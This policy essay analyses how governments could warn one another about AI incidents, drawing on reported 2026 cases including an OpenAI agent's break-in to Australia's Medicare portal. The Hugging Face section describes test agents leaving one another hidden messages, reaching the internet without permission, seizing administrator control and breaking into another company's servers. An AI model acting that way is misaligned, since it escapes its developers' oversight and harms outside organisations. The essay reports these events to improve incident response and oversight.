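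If a company never reports an incident, no route can carry a warning about it. If companies told their governments about only 30% of incidents, C would receive through two independent routes 0.3 × 0.82, or about 25%, of the warnings it needed. If companies reported 60% and only the first route existed, C would receive 0.6 × 0.64, or about 38%. These percentages are invented, but when companies report this little, improving their reporting helps more than adding another channel between governments.

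### The Medicare portal

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the events, with times given in Australian Eastern time.

| Time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
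| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff begin to assess the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | The Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, learns of the break-in | 88 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
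| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said 84 days passed between the break-in and the e-mail, counting from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the break-in happened. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is about 83 days.

OpenAI's delay in sharing what it knew about the break-in is an example of the usual failure at the second step. It found the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. The company then waited about 29 days and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)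 reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The e-mail was a reasonable first notice. In it, OpenAI described how the model had got in and what it had read, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. Gallagher said staff checked the inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Nobody acknowledged the message for a day and a half.

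Services Australia then spent four days confirming the flaw before it told the Signals Directorate, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating matched the damage, since the portal held statistics and no patient records, but it did not reflect what the incident meant for other governments, whose websites the same model might also have tried. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether anyone had told Australia's own AI Safety Institute, nobody had.

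The documents also show that a victim may want a warning held back. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual agreement. The portal was already offline by then, so secrecy no longer protected that server.

The timeline up to 19 September contains no message from the US government to Australia. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government directly. A channel between governments could not have helped during the 83 days unless OpenAI had told the US government earlier, and no published account reports that it did.

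### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, during tests of their hacking ability. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the company's own dates for what followed. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

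On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files they had recovered, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the break-in began, and announced the incident publicly on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the delay as "roughly ten" days.

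The dates after 13 July come largely from OpenAI's account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had earlier signals. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI shut it down, reported the flaw to its maker on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight,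 some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The best opportunity for a warning was on 5 July. Agents had clearly escaped their developer's control, which Gomez and colleagues treat as grounds for escalation even when nobody has been hurt. Under a 24-hour reporting rule, a government would have known by 6 July, five days before the break-in, and an official could have asked why it was safe to resume the tests. Notifying other states at that point would have been less useful, because they could do nothing about a test inside an American company.

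The next table shows what each onward rule could have changed in the two cases. It assumes that OpenAI had told the US government about each incident on the day the company understood it, and that the government had followed the rule.

| Onward rule | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral link between Washington and Beijing | No change for Australia | Beijing hears up to a day before the announcement |
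| Inner group first, then a hold | Australia hears about four weeks earlier, if it is in the group | Allies hear up to a day earlier |
| All layers at once | Australia hears about four weeks earlier | Every state hears up to a day earlier |
| All layers at once, and the hub can act alone | No further gain, because no victim had noticed anything | At best, every state hears about four days earlier |

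No onward rule would have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case, because nobody knew about the break-in. The four weeks saved after that come almost entirely from the assumption that OpenAI reports at once. How much the choice of rule matters depends mainly on who is in the inner group. If the victim had been a ministry in a country outside Washington's alliances, the second rule would have added a further three days.

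The hub's own powers help in the Hugging Face case because the victim spoke up. On 16 July a hub could have asked every government whether one of its companies had been testing hacking agents, and the US government would have had 24 hours to ask its developers. OpenAI had the records of 27 June and 5 July, so it might have made the connection on 17 July instead of 20 July. It might also have honestly answered that it knew of nothing, as its message to Hugging Face that day suggests. The intrusion had ended on 13 July, so an earlier answer would have mattered most to a state that suspected a foreign attack.

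OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but waited a month to tell Australia. One difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI's published procedure also puts incidents that affect outside organisations on a "Slow Track" for public disclosure, although it promises an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can make sense while a flaw is unfixed, but it doesn't justify delaying notice to the victim.

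### A drill

Governments can test most of this procedure before they need it. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises ranging from checks that a contact point answers to full rehearsals of a major accident, which are held every few years. Romania hosted a full rehearsal in June 2025, based on an imaginary accident at its Cernavodă nuclear plant.

An AI drill could start at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, when the organisers plant false traces of an escaped agent in a developer's monitoring system. The on-call engineer would not know it was a test until a supervisor who knew about the drill confirmed that the engineer had raised the alarm. After that, every message would carry the word "exercise" so nobody in D mistook it for a real intrusion. The warning would go through all eight steps, from the company to the contact points of B, C, D and E. Halfway through, the organisers would switch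 off the hub for two hours without telling anyone, to test whether the second route was separate.

The organisers should measure:

- the time that each step took, and above all the time between the planted traces and the company's call to its government;
- the share of contact points where a named person acknowledged the alert within an hour;
- whether the protective instruction reached the last recipient with the same meaning as the original;
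- the share of states that carried out the instruction on a test computer;
- which states received the warning by only one route, or not at all.

The fourth measure is the easiest to forget. A state can acknowledge a message within minutes even if nobody there knows which of its ministries run the software.

One successful drill is weak evidence that an alert system is reliable. Even twenty passes in a row on unannounced drills would not rule out a failure rate of 14%, since a system that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all twenty. Small, frequent tests of single steps would provide evidence faster than a large exercise every three years.

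A drill also can't test whether a government will answer the telephone during a quarrel, or admit a failure it could hide. Organisers can come a little closer to testing this by giving one team a scenario in which its own country's most valuable company is at fault and letting the team decide when to call. How long the team argues is also worth recording.

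## Checking which states would be left uninformed

A drill shows which contact points answer the telephone, but it misses states that have no contact point to call. Finding those states means going through the membership lists.

Governments have designed only two arrangements for warning each other about AI incidents, the US-China channel and the EU's reporting rules, which together include 29 states. The table also includes the UN's voluntary directory of computer-security contacts and the groups in which governments already discuss AI safety.

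| Channels counted | UN members with a seat | UN members without one |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and EU rules | 29 | 164 |
| Those two, plus the institutes' network and the G7 | 36 | 157 |
| All of those, plus the UN directory of cyber contacts | More than 100 | At most 92 |

The 36 states are the 27 EU members, the United States, China, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The G7 adds no states, because all its members are already on this list. The count of 36 is generous, because the institutes' network has no alert function and the US-China channel has no published rules.

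The 157 states outside have roughly 5.6 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's population. They include all 33 UN members in Latin America and the Caribbean and 53 of the 54 in Africa. Many are poor or small, but India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are outside too. Five of the nine states with nuclear weapons are also outside: Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If D, the rival whose power grid the runaway agent entered, were India, no AI channel would connect it to A. Russia does have its old missile-notice link to Washington, which also covers serious cyber incidents.

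Two newer groups don't change the count of uninformed states, because neither has announced a way to send alerts. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. If both groups set up alert systems, some states would belong to two rival systems and others would still belong to none.

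### No channel, a silent channel or a useless alert

E, whose ministries run the same faulty software as the agent's victims, may have no seat anywhere. The remedy for that is membership.

But a state can also belong to a network and still not be alerted. Australia is a founding member of the institutes' network, yet it learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal from an e-mail that OpenAI sent to a public inbox. The officials listed in the cyber directory aren't required to call one another either. Fixing this would take a duty to send alerts and a way to notice when nobody has sent one, rather than more members.

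A third state, E, may get the alert and be unable to use it. For example, the notice might name a remote-access program, but E's duty officer doesn't know which ministries run it because a contractor in B installed it years ago. E has been warned, but its systems are as exposed as before. A speaker in a United Nations transcript warned against rules that assume every country has advanced networks, computing resources and specialist regulators. In 2025, 5G networks covered 70% of people in the Asia-Pacific region and 12% in Africa.

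The effects of the three gaps multiply. Suppose 100 states have a contact point, governments send half the alerts they should, and 60% of the states that receive an alert follow its advice. An average alert then protects 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 states. Giving all 193 states a contact point would raise that to about 58. Persuading the original 100 to send 90% of the alerts they should would instead raise it from 30 to 54. The percentages are invented, but a campaign for universal membership could succeed and still leave most states unprotected.

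### Whether small channels weaken universal ones

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states keep control of international rules by splitting them among many narrow agreements, and by moving to a new forum when an old one starts to serve weaker states. Daniel Drezner similarly argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that overlapping institutions let the strongest governments pick whichever suits the case.

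The argument applies to AI alerts even if every government acts in good faith. Washington can learn of a Chinese incident from Beijing and of a European one from its allies, so it gains little from a universal channel. The states that would gain most can't build such a channel without the governments that host the AI companies.

Moisés Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009) recommends instead bringing together the smallest number of countries that can make a real difference to a problem, whose agreement can then become the basis for a wider one. Downs himself, with David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, had made a formal version of this argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, a group that starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits others in stages often ends up with deeper commitments than one that admits everybody at the start, because reluctant founders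 weaken the first rules.

That model fits tariffs better than warnings because it admits states according to how much they are willing to do, whereas an alert system has to reach states according to how exposed they are. E may have nothing to offer the group and still urgently need the warning.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force as proof that governments can build institutions quickly when they want to, but the two differ widely in reach. The task force began in 1989 with sixteen members and the aim of stopping money laundering. More than 200 jurisdictions now accept its standards, partly because it publishes lists of countries that fall short, so many states adopted rules they had no part in writing. The energy agency, whose members hold emergency oil stocks and release them together, dates from 1974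 and still has only a little over thirty members. The task force needed non-members to cooperate because criminals could move their money to any country that didn't, whereas the energy agency's members could help one another without most of the world.

An AI alert system resembles both. A's government needs the cooperation of any country where copies of the agent are running, so it has a reason to inform that country but no such reason to inform E.

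### Missile-launch notices

For more than twenty years, governments have notified one another of missile launches through bilateral agreements and a broad multilateral code, so the two arguments can be compared with what states did.

| Year | Arrangement | Who receives notices | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | US-Soviet agreement on launches of long-range ballistic missiles | The other party | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
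| 2000 | US-Russia memorandums on a joint warning centre (June) and on launch notices (December) | The two parties, with others able to join later | The centre never opened |
| 2002 | Hague Code of Conduct | All subscribing states | Grew from 93 subscribers to more than 140 |
| 2005 | India-Pakistan agreement on ballistic missile tests | The other party | India joined the Code in 2016; Pakistan has stayed out |
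| 2009 | Russia-China agreement on launches of missiles and space rockets | The other party | The two governments extended it for ten years in 2020 |

Missile launch notices give some support to the idea that small channels prepare states for larger ones. Notices under the Code give the class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. Washington and Moscow had exchanged nearly the same information since 1988, and the same American office could send both kinds of notice. India could join the Code without giving up its agreement with Pakistan.

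The United States subscribed to the Code at its launch in November 2002 but gave the other subscribing states no launch notices for more than seven years, although it had the longest experience of sending them. It had tied its notices to a system it planned to run with Russia, which was never built. Russia sent notices for some years, then announced in early 2008 that it would suspend them for a year, complaining that the United States sent none. The United States announced only in 2010 that it would start.

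This doesn't prove that the bilateral project caused the delay. The Pentagon had reasons to keep launches quiet, and the Bush administration might have held back even without a plan for a joint centre. But the plan gave the administration a respectable reason to wait, and the Code had no deadline that would have made waiting a breach.

China has never subscribed to the Code. It has a launch notification agreement with Russia, the neighbour most likely to mistake a Chinese launch for an attack. On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in more than four decades. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, but Japan and Kiribati said they had received none. Japan's membership of the Code didn't help because China wasn't a member.

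In one respect, the missile record makes AI alerts look easier than they would be. Launches are planned, and the government that sends the notice is usually the one firing the missile, so it knows the facts a day ahead. A government that took eight years to share news of its own scheduled tests would probably be even slower to share news of a private company's accident.

### Whom governments say they want to warn

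The United States has promised warnings to one foreign government. Bessent said in November that the dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump objected to global AI regulation at the UN General Assembly in September, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), and again in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

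*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. The force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report them to federal officials. It acted after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The US government was both the victim of that incident and the government Anthropic informed. Nothing published about Michael's process covers incidents whose victim is a foreign ministry. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House doesn't fill this gap, since it requires no notice to regulators and sets no deadlines, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno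 inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame AI") points out.

Beijing talks about inclusion more readily, though its firmest commitment is also to one partner. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Speaking to a wider audience in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to set up early-warning and emergency-response systems. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, quotes that speech and proposes starting with designated AI emergency contact points in the relevant agencies on both sides. Xiao works at Tsinghua University and doesn't speak for the government, and neither does Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao. In *Development, Application, and Governance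 of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Sun insists that the two powers aren't building a "G2" and suggests that they invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, then take it to the UN. That would follow Naím's sequence, but for a principle, and both governments would give up more by promising to pass on warnings.

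The EU already warns its own members. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that the EU will work with countries including Canada on early warnings, model evaluation and AI security. She hasn't said that the partners would include countries with no AI industry.

The middle powers have gone furthest in public. On 21 September, leaders called on governments and regional organisations to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents, and for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the call's first supporters. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not (The Jakarta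 Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The call falls short of a duty to notify, because a government could share a report months after an incident and still comply. The leaders also proposed that an international institution convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, but crossing a threshold is a different event from an accident.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that the risks cross borders and that governments must keep finding ways to involve more countries (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Canada has the most specific plan, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, also proposed sharing lessons from AI incidents at the APEC summit,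 but the Canadian account of his meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the board urgent but wouldn't confirm that it will exist (Karadeglija, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, 2026).

If an AI board copied the membership of the Financial Stability Board, which has about two dozen member jurisdictions, ten more UN members would get a seat: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey. The total would rise from 36 to 46, leaving 147 outside. The additions would include several of the states most able to retaliate.

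African and other developing states mostly put capacity ahead of alerts. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The speaker in the UN transcript wanted "minimum practical compatibility" in incident reporting and other areas, with each country adopting it at a pace its institutions can manage. This seems to be a response to the third gap, since an alert is of little use to a ministry that can't act on it, though it is sometimes taken as a lack of interest in safety.

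### Ways to reach the states outside

The simplest remedy is a duty to warn any affected state, whatever groups it belongs to. Each existing channel could add one sentence to its rules requiring members to warn any outsider they learn is in danger. This would need no new institution, and C, which has been hacked and doesn't know it, would be told. But the word "affected" leaves out E unless the rule also covers states that share the flaw. Beijing and Washington would resist the duty most, because each would have to accept that the other might repeat its admissions to third countries.

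Regional hubs would suit smaller states better than a distant global office. Several regions, including the Pacific islands, Southeast Asia and the Americas, already have networks of government computer-security teams. Their staff know one another, can translate a notice into local languages, and may know which contractor installs software across the region. Africa CDC shows that a regional body can also raise an alarm itself. But relaying notices from the global hub to ministries through a regional hub adds a step that can fail, and in a region with a dominant power, the hub's staff may be reluctant to embarrass it. Both problems shrink if the global hub also sends every notice directly to each state and the regional staff concentrate on helping states respond.

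Observer seats are appealing partly because they are easy to grant. The International Energy Agency has made China and India association countries without giving them full membership. For climate talks, Robyn Eckersley proposed in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012) that a small council include the most vulnerable states alongside the most capable and the most responsible. An AI group could likewise reserve two or three seats for states that host no AI company. But observers usually attend meetings and don't necessarily get alerts. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records participants asking for inclusion beyond symbolic participation. Opening a meeting to every state doesn't ensure that all of them attend, either. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations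 from 163 countries at a meeting open to all 193 UN members.

Sharing technical staff would do the most to solve the problem of alerts that nobody can use. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. If each of the 157 outside states staffed its own post, they would need 785 analysts in total. Six regional desks with three analysts on every shift would need 90. Expertise is scarce even in rich countries. According to Delo, the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The analysts needn't all come from allied countries. Xiao notes that an open-source Chinese model reportedly helped to contain the Hugging Face intrusion.

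*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI in July. That fund might pay for regional alert desks. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part in the UN talks. It also suggests that small groups of countries pilot joint projects and share the results openly. A regional alert desk would make a good pilot.

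The last remedy is a log of who was told and when, which the hub would publish perhaps six months after each incident. The log would let Kiribati or Kenya see that another state heard three days earlier, and governments that expect such a comparison may notify others sooner, though publication would come too late to help during the emergency itself. The public knows the timeline of the Medicare case because an Australian minister released the e-mails, which few governments would choose to do. Senders could ask the hub to remove a name or a time for security reasons, and the hub should then publish the number of removals.

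The duty to warn affected states and the log should come first, since neither needs new staff. The regional desks matter more in the long run. Observer seats alone would mostly increase the number of members.

### The objection to telling everyone

A government might object that warning all 192 other states means warning its enemies. Sending a warning to more states does make a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 11% with twelve recipients and about 85% with 192. Even without a leak, some recipients' own intelligence services would use the warning.

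Rival states could also use the alerts politically, by exaggerating another country's accidents or demanding a UN debate each time an American model misbehaved. A notice can also expose the states it is meant to protect. Once A announces that a program has a flaw, attackers can look for ministries that are slow to fix it, and E's may be the slowest. Governments already withhold such information from their own public. In December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected some 125,000 documents, Solomon declined to give details of the investigation.

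The answer to concerns about leaks is to assume they will happen. The short notice goes to all and the details to only a few, so the notice contains nothing that A would mind publishing. If it leaks, more people disconnect the program. Strict limits on content also help against political misuse. A form with fields for the system, the time and the advice leaves little room for accusation, and a published log would show who files trivial notices against whom.

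The concern about exposure is harder to answer. Sometimes an attacker needs only the product's name, and E may take weeks to repair what others repair overnight. In those cases, a reasonable compromise is to delay the notice for up to 72 hours while E's regional desk quietly helps it prepare. The risk of exposure doesn't justify withholding the notice altogether, because attackers who have already found the flaw can exploit it without the notice.

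A universal duty to notify could leave out the states where the worst incidents are likely to start, which seems to me at least as serious a problem as leaks and one that better drafting won't fix. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. If the other 191 states signed, the duty would cover almost every state that might need a warning, but only about a tenth of the computing power from which the worst incidents are likely to come. The Hague Code had the same problem with China's missile test. A universal duty therefore needs at least one of the two powers, and the United States, which rejects global rules, would be the more valuable signatory.

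### Tests of inclusion

Anyone could check a layered system against these figures once a year:

- the share of the 193 UN members whose contact point answers an unannounced test within an hour, broken down by region and income;
- for each serious incident, the number of hours between the first state's warning and the last one's;
- the share of affected states that heard from an official channel before the news appeared in the press;
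- the share of recipients that carried out the protective step within 72 hours;
- the number of alerts that came from states outside the inner groups, and how many of those the hub passed on.
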